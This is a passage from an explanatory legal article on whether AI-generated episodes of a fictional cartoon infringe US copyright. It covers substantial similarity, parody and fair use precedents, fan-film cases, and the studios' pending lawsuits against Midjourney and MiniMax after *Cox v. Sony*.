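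One video almost certainly infringes. It closely follows an existing episode, in which the ferry lands on the wrong bank and Pim lures forty ghosts back on board with soup. The model reworded some jokes and added a storm, but the plot, the characters, the order of events and most of the dialogue match. The video is therefore substantially similar under the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test, and any ordinary viewer would see that it is the same episode. A judge in New York would reach the same result. Adding the storm doesn't help, because the video still copies the rest of the story.

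Another episode has a new plot, in which Brack and Pim cater a wedding at a lighthouse. No episode of the series has a similar plot, so a claim over the plot would fail. The characters, however, are the studio's, including the ear trumpet and the counting. Brack easily meets the Ninth Circuit's test for protecting characters from the Batmobile case, and the *Rocky* and Martin rulings both suggest that a new plot does not excuse copying the characters. Infringement is nearly as certain here as for the copied episode. It would be less certain if the only character taken from the series were a dockhand who had appeared once and said nothing.

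The lookalike video is much harder to judge. Captain Crake is a stork in an orange raincoat with a tin ear trumpet, who counts in eights. The cook is a vole with a colander on his head. Changing the names doesn't help, and McDonald's lost despite small changes to the costumes. If Crake also has Brack's face, voice and habits, a jury would probably find infringement, as the *CoComelon* jury did with JoJo. If Crake is instead a cheerful young stork who is hopeless at steering, the studio has a weaker case, because the overall impression is different, as it was with Hinkley. The result in cases between these two would probably depend on the jury. A model trained only on *Low Tide Ferry* has examples of just one captain, so it may draw something closer to Brack than the user intended.

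The fourth video is about a family of hedgehogs who run a mountain railway. The outlines are thick and brown, and everything is teal or orange. Anyone who knows *Low Tide Ferry* would recognise the look, and the studio could argue that the video captures its total concept and feel. That argument would probably fail at the extrinsic stage, where the court would set the style aside and find different characters, places and events. The video very likely doesn't infringe, provided the model hasn't reproduced something specific from the show. The studio should check the backgrounds, since a station platform that matches the show's ferry landing plank for plank could change the answer.

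The last one is a realistic drama with human characters, and it shares only the premise of a woman who inherits the boat that carries the dead. Boatmen ferried the dead in Greek myth, long before copyright existed, and the premise is as general as the feuding families in *Nichols*. The studio would lose, almost certainly without a trial. It would have a better chance only if the two shows also shared a long series of specific events, as Fox claimed *Star Wars* and *Battlestar Galactica* did.

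## Can parody, fan use or private use excuse an unlicensed episode?

The retold soup episode and the new story in which Brack and Pim cater a wedding, two of the imaginary *Low Tide Ferry* videos, almost certainly take too much from the show. Their maker could still avoid liability by proving fair use. Courts put that burden on the defendant, so the studio would not have to prove lost sales. A judge would weigh the four statutory factors for each finished video, and might find it unfair even if the training was lawful.

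### Parody and satire

American law has no separate exception for parody, unlike European Union law, which has one for caricature, parody and pastiche. Parodists in the United States rely on fair use instead, and the leading case on parody as fair use involved a pop song.

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked permission to make a comic version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released it even though the publisher refused. A federal appeals court held that the song's commercial character and heavy borrowing ruled out fair use, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). Justice David Souter wrote that commercial character is only one factor, and that a parody has to imitate its target to make its point. A satire that mocks something else "can stand on its own two feet", so it needs some other justification for borrowing. The Court sent the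 case back without declaring the song lawful, partly because neither side had offered evidence about the market for an ordinary rap version.

Suppose someone generates an episode of *Low Tide Ferry* in which the ghosts go on strike because Brack has interrupted every goodbye in the series with a joke and never let them mourn. That episode criticises the show, and it needs Brack to do so. Another episode makes fun of budget airlines by having Brack and Pim charge the dead for hand luggage and sell them priority boarding. It may be funnier, but the joke would work on any boat with any crew, so the studio could reasonably question the use of its characters.

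Courts have drawn much the same distinction with books. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit rejected a parody defence for *The Cat NOT in the Hat!*, which retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in Dr. Seuss's style without commenting on his work. In 2001 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for three south-eastern states, lifted an injunction against *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that reuses the characters and plot of *Gone with the Wind* to attack its romantic picture of slavery. A retelling that criticises the original can therefore borrow a great deal from it.

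Satire can also be fair use. Souter noted that a satirist needs less justification when the public is unlikely to substitute the new work for the original. A thirty-second sketch about airlines would be safer on this point than a full-length episode.

An episode can be a parody even though the neural network did not intend one, because courts ask whether people can reasonably perceive a parody. But judges distrust explanations that defendants come up with after being sued, and the user's saved prompts would be evidence of what the user wanted. Someone who had typed "a new episode, exactly like the show" would have trouble presenting the result as criticism.

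### An episode with the same purpose

Many defendants whose work was not parody have argued that they added something new. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of the musician Prince once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made the illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover. The foundation received $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

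The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning, turning a vulnerable man into an icon. Seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough for the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, to favor the foundation. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him. If a new commercial work has the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, the first factor will probably weigh against it unless the user has another good reason for copying.

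Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that a looser rule would effectively eliminate the owner's right to make derivative works. Sequels and spin-offs nearly always add new expression, and they still need a licence. She added that a magazine's preference for an unauthorised sequel over the original short story would not make the sequel fair. By contrast, Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans used the company's label to comment on consumerism, while the label was designed to sell soup.

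A generated episode meant to amuse fans of the series serves the same purpose as the series, which weighs against fair use. The other factors also weigh against it, because the series is fiction, the episode takes its main characters, and the owner sells new episodes.

The justices decided only the first factor, and only for that one magazine licence. Justice Elena Kagan wrote a sharp dissent. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), predicted a decade or more of renewed disputes over the doctrine. That uncertainty matters most for art that heavily reworks its source. The case against a straightforward new episode does not depend on *Warhol*, because defendants who made much the same argument, including the makers of a *Star Trek* film, had already lost.

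### The *Star Trek* film *Axanar*

Alec Peters, a long-time fan, wanted to make a *Star Trek* film about the Battle of Axanar, which the original series mentions, and its hero, Garth of Izar, a starship captain who appears in a single episode. He wanted a professional crew, some of whom had worked on *Star Trek* itself. His company released a 21-minute film, *Prelude to Axanar*, free on YouTube and used it to help raise more than a million dollars from fans for a full-length feature. Paramount and CBS, which owned the *Star Trek* films and television series respectively, sued before he could make the feature. The company had finished the shooting script, which gave the judge enough to compare with *Star Trek*.

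In *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Axanar Productions, Inc.* (2017), Judge Gary Klausner of the federal trial court in Los Angeles found that Garth was protected under the Batmobile test. The films also used Klingons, Vulcans, their costumes, the Federation's saucer-shaped ships, transporters, phasers and the Klingon language. Klausner thought some of these might not be protectable alone, but the combination was. Peters's team had aimed to make a film true to *Star Trek* "down to excruciating details", and Klausner repeatedly used the phrase against them. The argument that Peters had written his own story about an obscure character failed, as a similar argument had in the *Rocky* case.

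The similarity was enough for the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test, and Klausner left the intrinsic test to a jury. But he ruled that if the jury found infringement, fair use would not excuse it. All four factors favoured the studios:

- **Purpose.** A faithful prequel has no further purpose, and Peters had said he wanted to give fans a new way to get the content they wanted. His lawyers called the films mockumentaries, which Wikipedia describes as a form of parody, but Klausner could find no criticism of *Star Trek* in them.
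- **Nature of the work.** *Star Trek* is published fiction, which copyright protects strongly.
- **Amount.** Nobody could put a percentage on it, but the borrowed elements ran through the whole film and gave it the feel of *Star Trek*.
- **Market.** A prequel is the kind of work the studios make or license, and CBS was about to launch a series of its own set before the original.

Peters pointed out that he was giving the films away. Klausner held that they were still commercial because Peters had paid no licence fee, had used *Prelude* to raise money, and hoped that the project would lead to other work. He also thought that free distribution might increase the harm, since fans could choose the free film over the paid one. The possibility that *Axanar* had promoted *Star Trek* did not help Peters's defence.

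The parties settled within three weeks, before any jury heard the case. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *CBS, Paramount and Axanar settle* (2017) reproduces a joint statement in which Peters and his company accepted that both films had "crossed boundaries" and promised substantial changes. The company said it could keep *Prelude* on YouTube without advertisements and make the feature as two 15-minute segments, according to TheWrap's *Paramount, CBS Settle 'Star Trek' Fan Film Lawsuit*. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Klausner's ruling, and it does not bind other judges. It is still among the very few federal rulings on a fan film.

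### What the studios tolerate

Paramount and CBS had published rules for fan films in June 2016, during the lawsuit. In *Fan Films*, the version on the *Star Trek* website, the studios say they will not object to an amateur production that meets certain conditions. It must tell its story in under 15 minutes, or in two parts totalling no more than 30, with no sequels. It may raise up to $50,000 but must earn nothing from viewers or advertisers. The participants must be unpaid, and none may ever have worked on an official *Star Trek* production. The content must be original, with no clips or recreations of existing scenes.

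The rules do not mention AI. Someone working alone with a video generator could easily meet the conditions on pay and fundraising, but would have to keep the video short and check that the model had not recreated an old scene. An episode as long as the 50-minute *Doctor Who* video would be too long.

A film that follows the rules can still infringe copyright. The studios state that the rules are "not a license" and that they can withdraw them at any time. Oakdale Leader's *CBS and Paramount have a new set of guidelines* reports that John Van Citters, a CBS vice president, said the company did not intend to pursue fan films for breaches that were not egregious. Most fans who make episodes without permission rely on this sort of tolerance, and few will ever need to test a fair use defence.

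### Mash-ups

Video generators make it easy to put the cast of one series into the world of another. In 2016, David Gerrold, who had written for *Star Trek*, and two colleagues did something similar by hand in *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a book that placed Captain Kirk's crew in the landscapes of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The illustrator spent about seven hours copying one drawing of a machine, down to the line work.

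A trial judge found this mash-up fair, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. Comicmix LLC* (2020). The judges said that mash-ups can be fair use, but this one made no comment on Dr. Seuss. It replaced his characters but kept his world and message. The publisher, ComicMix, admitted it could have used a different children's book, which suggested that it had chosen this one to get attention. The book also copied from 14 of the original's 24 pages. ComicMix argued that it had used only five of nearly sixty Dr. Seuss books. The judges called this "fake math", because it would give prolific authors less protection. A defendant who borrows heavily from one episode could expect a similar answer if he argued that he had left hundreds of others alone.

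The Dr. Seuss company had already licensed books based on *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and had worked with the makers of the Muppets on a television series. It did not have to show that it planned a *Star Trek* version. The judges also considered what would happen if anybody could publish such mash-ups, and named *Oh the Places Yoda'll Go!* as one possible result.

### *Nothing, Forever*

*Nothing, Forever* is a harder case, and no court has ruled on it. This animated sitcom began streaming around the clock on Twitch, a live video site, in December 2022. The language model GPT-3 wrote the dialogue, and crude computer-animated figures performed it in synthetic voices. The characters, a comedian named Larry Feinberg and his three friends, obviously resembled the cast of *Seinfeld*.

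The show's makers would first argue that they had not infringed. SeinfeldLaw's *Artificial Intelligence and Seinfeld ("Nothing Forever")* (2023), a post on a legal blog, says liability was unlikely because the names and voices were different and the sets were generic. That seems right for most of the stream, but a show that is generated continuously can infringe at any moment. PC Gamer's *Watch AI generate weird Seinfeld episodes about nothing, forever* (2023) describes it recreating an actual *Seinfeld* skit.

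If a court did find infringement, the parody defence would depend on what the show was mocking. One of its creators, Skyler Hartle, told PC Gamer that it was a parody of 1990s sitcoms. The other, Brian Habersberger, described it in 404 Media's *'This…Is Horrible': AI Seinfeld Fans Say It's Jumped the Shark* as spoofing sitcoms that go nowhere and whose characters never grow. Those statements would weaken the defence, because making fun of a genre does not explain why the show needed *Seinfeld*'s characters. But *Seinfeld* is famous as a "show about nothing", and an endless stream of aimless talk by stiff copies of its cast looks a lot like a joke about that. A judge could reasonably see it as a comment on *Seinfeld* despite the creators' statements.

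The market factor also leans towards the creators. Viewers seem unlikely to give up *Seinfeld* for a stream whose characters' legs bend the wrong way when they sit down, though a better model would weaken that argument. However, the stream was commercial, since Cartoon Brew reported that it offered a $4.99 monthly subscription. *Seinfeld*'s official Twitter account linked to the stream, but that did not grant a licence. NBC had also liked the *Seinfeld* quiz book, which was still found to infringe. Twitch suspended the stream after Feinberg told an offensive joke, and it returned in March 2023 with an entirely new cast. Habersberger told 404 Media that he could not say why the cast had changed.

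### Watching at home

A viewer who generates an episode, watches it alone and deletes it has still made a copy, and the copyright owner's rights to copy and adapt the series apply even in private. Whether fair use covers the viewer is an open question. The viewer's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorders, which held that people could tape broadcast programmes at home to watch later. But the studios had invited those viewers to watch the programmes free, and the tapes contained nothing new, whereas a generated episode gives the viewer more of the series than its owner has released.

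The viewer's strongest point is that one private episode harms nobody, and it is hard to see why the law should treat typing a story about Brack into a video generator more harshly than a child's drawing of him in a notebook. But under the market factor, courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and millions of people making their own episodes might stop paying for official ones. The answer may change if studios start selling the right to generate episodes, as Fable's talks with Disney suggested they might, because an unlicensed episode would then look more like a lost sale. This lost-sale argument is partly circular, since an owner could offer to license almost anything, so courts count only markets that owners would normally develop or license.

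Posting the episode online weakens the claim, even if the viewer charges nothing. A fan who raises no money is in a better position than Peters was, and the *Warhol* rule about shared purposes applies most clearly to commercial uses. But Klausner defined "commercial" so broadly that the term could cover a fan who gains only a reputation. Another judge might well reject that part of his ruling and still find that a free, full-length episode competes with the series.

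The AI company's position is different because it may charge for its service even when the resulting video is free. The Supreme Court requires judges to examine each use separately, so the customer's private purpose does not automatically become the company's. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on the educational purposes of the students who bought its course packs. By that reasoning, a company that sells new *Low Tide Ferry* episodes to thousands of subscribers could be making a commercial use even if every subscriber watches alone. The company could answer that, like a maker of video recorders, it sells a general tool and the customer decides what to make. That answer is weaker if the company advertises the characters or trains a model on that one show.

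## What have US courts said about AI services that generate studio characters?

Hollywood studios are suing two AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, over pictures and videos of characters such as Darth Vader and Homer Simpson. Midjourney argues that it sells a tool and its customers decide what to make. No judge or jury has yet decided whether any of the pictures infringe. Judges have ruled only on whether the studios' claims can go ahead and what evidence each side must hand over. In March 2026, in a case that did not involve AI, the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company responsible for what its customers copy.

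### The claims against Midjourney

Midjourney sells subscriptions to a service that generates pictures from typed descriptions. Disney and Universal sued the company in the federal trial court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) lists characters such as Homer Simpson, Darth Vader, Elsa from *Frozen*, Shrek and the Minions, and sets Midjourney's pictures beside images from the studios' own films and shows. The studios called the service a "virtual vending machine" and said that a subscriber who simply asked for Darth Vader in a particular setting would get a high-quality picture of him to download.

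The studios claim that Midjourney infringed directly by copying their works for training, and that it infringes again whenever it generates or displays a picture of one of their characters. In case the court decides that the subscribers make the pictures, the studios also claim that Midjourney is secondarily liable for its subscribers' infringement.

The studios argue that Midjourney could easily stop generating their characters. It already blocks some violent and nude images, and it could also reject prompts that ask for the characters or check finished pictures for them, as other AI services do. After the suit began, Midjourney added a feature that turns pictures into short videos. In a *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides wrote for the judge, the studios said that Midjourney at first refused to animate some pictures of their characters, then removed this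 limit about two months later. If that is right, Midjourney can filter at least some of the characters and has chosen not to.

Warner Bros., DC Comics and Hanna-Barbera, the studio behind *The Flintstones* and *Scooby-Doo*, filed their own suit against Midjourney on 4 September 2025. The court merged it into the Disney case two months later, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025). Judge John Kronstadt is hearing both.

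Midjourney defends the training as fair use, which is a separate question. As for the pictures, it says in the joint report that users have made more than a billion and that the vast majority have nothing to do with the studios. It describes many of the rest as commentary or non-commercial fan art, and says some may have been made by the studios' own employees and contractors, who use Midjourney in their jobs. It also complains that the studios never used its takedown procedure, in which a copyright owner identifies a specific picture and the user gets a chance to defend it.

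The company also questions what the studios own, saying that many of the copyright registrations the studios cite exclude material relating to the characters. This is normal for a sequel, whose registration covers only what it adds, but it means the studios may have to rely on the registration for the first film or episode in which a character appeared. For the oldest works, the copyright may also depend on whether the owner met the notice and renewal rules of the time. These arguments could remove a few characters from the case but are unlikely to remove most.

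### Evidence about training and the studios' own AI

Midjourney also asked for documents on how the studios develop and use image and video generators, and argued that they could not condemn a technology while benefiting from it. It said that if Disney trains similar models, that amounts to admitting that such models produce something new, which would help Midjourney's fair use defence.

Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin mostly rejected this reasoning on 15 June 2026. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that Richlin considered the first fair use factor to be about what Midjourney did with the studios' works, not what the studios do elsewhere in their business. Courts also regularly reject the excuse that everybody else is doing it. Midjourney's "unclean hands" defence requires serious misconduct by the claimant that relates directly to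 the claim and has injured the defendant, and Richlin did not think the documents would show that.

He did order the studios to produce some of what Midjourney wanted. They must show when they approved AI-generated pictures or videos of the characters in the case for consumers, and what they have done to develop or train models for that purpose. This evidence bears on market harm. A studio that sells AI-made pictures of its characters, or plans to, can more easily argue that Midjourney is taking its customers, but the documents could also show that the studios have modest plans or none.

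Midjourney asked for a review of these limits. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported in July that the company was insisting on details of the studios' internal use. According to *Midjourney* (Sizov, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the company argued that the studios could now pick out documents supporting their claims of market harm and hold back the rest. Midjourney also said that if the studios were training models on unlicensed material to draw storyboards, this would show that the practice was an industry custom, even though no viewer saw the results. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called the request a fishing expedition. He said the studios did not want to shut Midjourney down, only to stop it copying their films and shows.

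The studios have had more success getting evidence from Midjourney. On 29 September 2026 Richlin approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). It must copy everything, including captions, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

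The studios can therefore search the collection for frames from *The Simpsons* and count them, instead of inferring its contents from the model's pictures. That should settle whether Midjourney copied particular works for training, though not whether the copying was fair use.

### Who makes the picture?

The direct claim over the pictures can succeed only if Midjourney itself made or showed them. Lawyers call this requirement "volitional conduct", but it concerns whose action caused the copy and has little to do with what anyone intended.

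Midjourney's best precedent is a 2008 Second Circuit ruling on Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its own computers instead of on a box at home. The judges held that the customer, not Cablevision, made each recording. They distinguished between asking an employee to make a copy and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. By that reasoning, a subscriber who types "Darth Vader" makes the picture, not Midjourney.

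But an image generator does more than a recorder. Cablevision's customers chose an existing programme, and the machine copied it. A Midjourney subscriber who types two words does not supply the shape of the helmet, the control panel on the chest or the cape. Those details come from weights that Midjourney adjusted on pictures it collected. In the case against MiniMax, the studios say the videos often contain costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt did not mention.

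Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the entertainment lawyer Robert Rosenberg says that Midjourney created the disputed pictures itself, whereas YouTube hosts videos that other people made. Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, points out that users may treat a generated picture as a draft and change it before using it. The answer may depend on the prompt. The company's argument is stronger when a user uploads a still from an episode and describes each shot, because that user has contributed far more than someone who types a character's name.

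Midjourney also displays users' pictures on its own website. Even if a court decided that the subscriber had made a picture of Homer, the studios could argue that showing it to other visitors was the company's own act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects websites that host users' material if, among other conditions, they remove infringing items after a notice. The lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Law disagreed about whether this protection covers a company whose own system generated the item.

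### How *Cox v. Sony* narrowed secondary liability

If the subscriber makes the picture, the studios have to rely on secondary liability, which can be vicarious or contributory. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. A company is contributorily liable if it helps the infringer in a way the law treats as blameworthy. For years, lower courts had found contributory liability where a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

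Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file-sharing, and over roughly two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but by Sony's count it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. A federal appeals court rejected the vicarious claim but upheld the contributory one because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

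All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The company actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. In 2005, for example, the Court held that a jury could find Grokster and another file-sharing company liable because they had promoted their software as a way to get copyrighted works.
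- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself escaped liability for its video recorders in 1984 because home taping was a lawful use.

Under *Cox*, a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe or fails to stop them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She objected that earlier decisions had left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting, and that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer it knew to be a pirate without risking liability. The Court did not consider vicarious liability, so *Cox* leaves that rule unchanged.

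Law professor Tyler Ochoa wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority had apparently rejected the old test based on knowledge and material contribution. The ruling soon affected lawsuits against AI companies. OpenAI asked for judgment on the *New York Times*'s contributory infringement claim, and the newspaper dropped the claim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

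Other claims have survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026), by a New York law firm, describes a suit in which authors accused the chip company NVIDIA of giving customers scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA said the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building AI, but the judge considered them separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. In another case, a judge in Los Angeles let a photographer sue X, formerly Twitter, for allegedly ignoring more than 100 takedown notices. The judge distinguished Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that insufficient action does not create liability, and a higher court may not follow it.

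The NVIDIA ruling could matter a great deal for a single-series model. A website that hosts thousands of models and add-on files obviously has lawful uses, but the owner of *The Simpsons* could base its claim on one LoRA file trained on the show. The uploader could answer that people might use the file to make parodies, which may be fair use, or scenes that contain nothing from the show. If the uploader had described the file as a way to get new *Simpsons* episodes, that would undermine this answer, and the owner could use the description as evidence of inducement.

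### The ruling against MiniMax

MiniMax is a Chinese company whose video generator, Hailuo AI, produces short clips from text. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and several of their subsidiaries sued it on 16 September 2025. Their complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), also named a Shanghai company and a Singaporean one, Nanonoble, as defendants. Those two companies asked Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., of the same Los Angeles court, to dismiss the case, and he refused on 22 May 2026.

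The fullest account is Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*. The defendants first argued that an American court had no power over them. Judge Blumenfeld disagreed because they had applied to register MINIMAX as a US trademark, which was enough of a connection at this stage.

They also argued that the studios had not shown that they owned registered copyrights in the characters, separate from those in the films and shows. Blumenfeld rejected this, relying on the Batmobile case, under which a work's copyright also covers any sufficiently distinctive characters in it. The studios had identified dozens of well-known characters that met this standard, so they did not need to plead a separate registration for each one. Midjourney has raised a related objection about registrations. Kronstadt does not have to follow Blumenfeld, but he may well agree.

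Blumenfeld found it plausible that Hailuo AI generated "near perfect likenesses" of the characters. His decision included one of the studios' examples, a picture with the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*. Likenesses that close are easier for a judge to compare than lookalikes, though a jury may still have to make some of the harder comparisons. The test could also change, because the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2026 to reconsider its "total concept and feel" standard, as Copyhype (2026) reported. Blumenfeld also let the claim over training go ahead, although Nanonoble had argued that the training took place abroad, where the US Copyright Act does not apply.

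Blumenfeld held that the studios had pleaded contributory liability because MiniMax's advertising amounted to affirmative steps to induce infringement. MiniMax marketed Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to the studios, it promoted the service on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with generated pictures and videos of their superheroes, and paid Instagram users to do the same. Blumenfeld wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reports.

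Blumenfeld found only that the claims were plausible. Like Orrick in the artists' case against Stability AI, he had to assume that the allegations were true. He did not find that MiniMax had copied anything, and the defendants can still dispute the advertisements, the training and the similarity of every clip, and argue fair use. Other studios can use the ruling to see what they need to allege, but not to predict how the case will end.

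Another lawsuit against a video generator, a proposed class action against Runway AI, concerns the scraping of people's YouTube videos for training, not the characters in the model's output. A federal judge in New York let it continue in November 2026, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

### Midjourney's attempt to use *Cox*

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim without a trial. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some users use it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that Midjourney actively encouraged infringement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)).

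The studios replied in August that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They said that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent, and that Midjourney had ignored vicarious liability in its motion (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney answered that the studios relied on conclusory claims and the conduct of third parties, none of which was the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). In mid-October PayAuthors listed the motion as still pending.

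Midjourney has a strong argument on one half of the *Cox* test. It has produced more than a billion pictures, most of them unrelated to the studios, so it clearly has substantial lawful uses. Its lack of filters will not make it liable by itself, because Thomas repeated that failing to prevent infringement is not enough. The studios' claim that Midjourney switched off its video filters is somewhat better evidence, since removing a safeguard is an act. But the company could say that it only went back to having no filters, which the law allows.

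So the motion probably depends on the studios' allegation that Midjourney uses their characters to promote its service. They have a good chance of keeping the claim if they have described specific advertisements, as they did in their case against MiniMax. But if they mean mainly that subscribers' pictures of Darth Vader appear in the website's public gallery, Midjourney can argue that it has not encouraged anyone to infringe.

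Even if Midjourney won this motion completely, most of the case would remain. The claims over training, direct infringement through the pictures, and vicarious infringement do not depend on *Cox*. Midjourney's control over its own system weakens its defence to the vicarious claim, because it already refuses some prompts, whereas an internet provider cannot directly control what its customers do online. The studios would also have to prove a direct financial benefit, which Sony failed to do against Cox, whose customers paid for internet access whether or not they pirated music. The studios could answer that some people subscribe to Midjourney because it draws famous characters so well. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that the company avoids copyright filters because its users like recognisable characters, but the studios would need evidence of this.

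A final decision is some way off. In the joint report, the studios proposed a December 2026 deadline for all motions, and Midjourney proposed the end of March 2027. Both sides expected a trial to last 14 days.

### Whose prompts count as evidence?

A studio's lawyers usually show what a generator can do by subscribing to it and entering prompts. In the MiniMax case, Nanonoble objected that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos that their own lawyers had generated. It cited a 1965 Ninth Circuit decision and argued that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) notes that the judge in Getty's London case against Stability AI had raised a similar doubt and wanted to know what ordinary users had produced "in the wild".

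In 1994 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar problem. A portrait company had sent an investigator to a photo shop with some of its copyrighted pictures. The shop copied them and then argued that the company had consented by asking. The judges disagreed, because the investigator was trying to stop the infringement, not to permit it. The studios could make the same argument when their lawyers ask an AI service to generate the studios' characters.

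The photo shop's employees, however, made the copies themselves, so the shop was the direct infringer no matter who had asked for them. If a court decides that the person who types the prompt makes the picture, then a picture prompted by a studio's lawyer is the studio's own and does not show that anyone else infringed. In 2025 a judge dismissed, with leave to amend, secondary infringement claims that music publishers had brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might prompt the company's chatbot to produce the lyrics.

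Blumenfeld accepted the lawyers' 52 videos for a limited purpose. He held that they made it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The blog quotes the lawyer Aaron Moss, who says the studios also pointed to videos of Spider-Man, Batman and the Simpsons that subscribers had posted on Instagram, and to posts on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube.

When Midjourney asked for more detail on how the studios' lawyers had obtained their examples, the studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints, but not the prompts whose results they had left out. Midjourney argued that this would let the studios pass off pictures they had engineered as typical. In a June 2026 order, Richlin protected the unused prompts as the lawyers' confidential preparation for a lawsuit, because they would reveal the lawyers' thinking. He added that Midjourney was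 free to search its own records for anything the lawyers had typed.

Tushnet, a law professor, criticises this part of the order. If the effort needed to get an infringing picture matters, a defendant needs to see the failed attempts too. Getting Darth Vader on the first attempt would suggest that any subscriber could get him, while getting him only after 300 attempts would suggest that the safeguards mostly work.

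Richlin thought the lawyers' prompts mattered little compared with those of ordinary subscribers, who had typed tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works. The two sides were finalising a method for drawing a statistical sample of these prompts. A fair sample would be much better evidence than anything the lawyers made, because it would show what paying customers asked for and what they got. It could also be used to test Midjourney's claim that many of the pictures are commentary or fan art, at least where the user's intent is clear from the prompt.

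Much of this dispute would disappear if the service were built on a single series. If a company trained its model only to make more *Low Tide Ferry*, nearly every subscriber would be asking for Brack and Pim, and the studio's lawyers could easily find ordinary users who got them.

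## Is it lawful to train a model on the episodes in the United States?

The studios suing Midjourney and MiniMax also object that the companies copied films and episodes to train their models. A developer without a licence has to defend that copying as fair use. American courts have ruled on that defence for two language models trained on books and for a search tool for lawyers, but not yet for a video generator. The developers of the language models won on training, and the search company lost. The search company's product is more like a single-series model than the language models are, even though it generated no new material.

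### Anthropic's library

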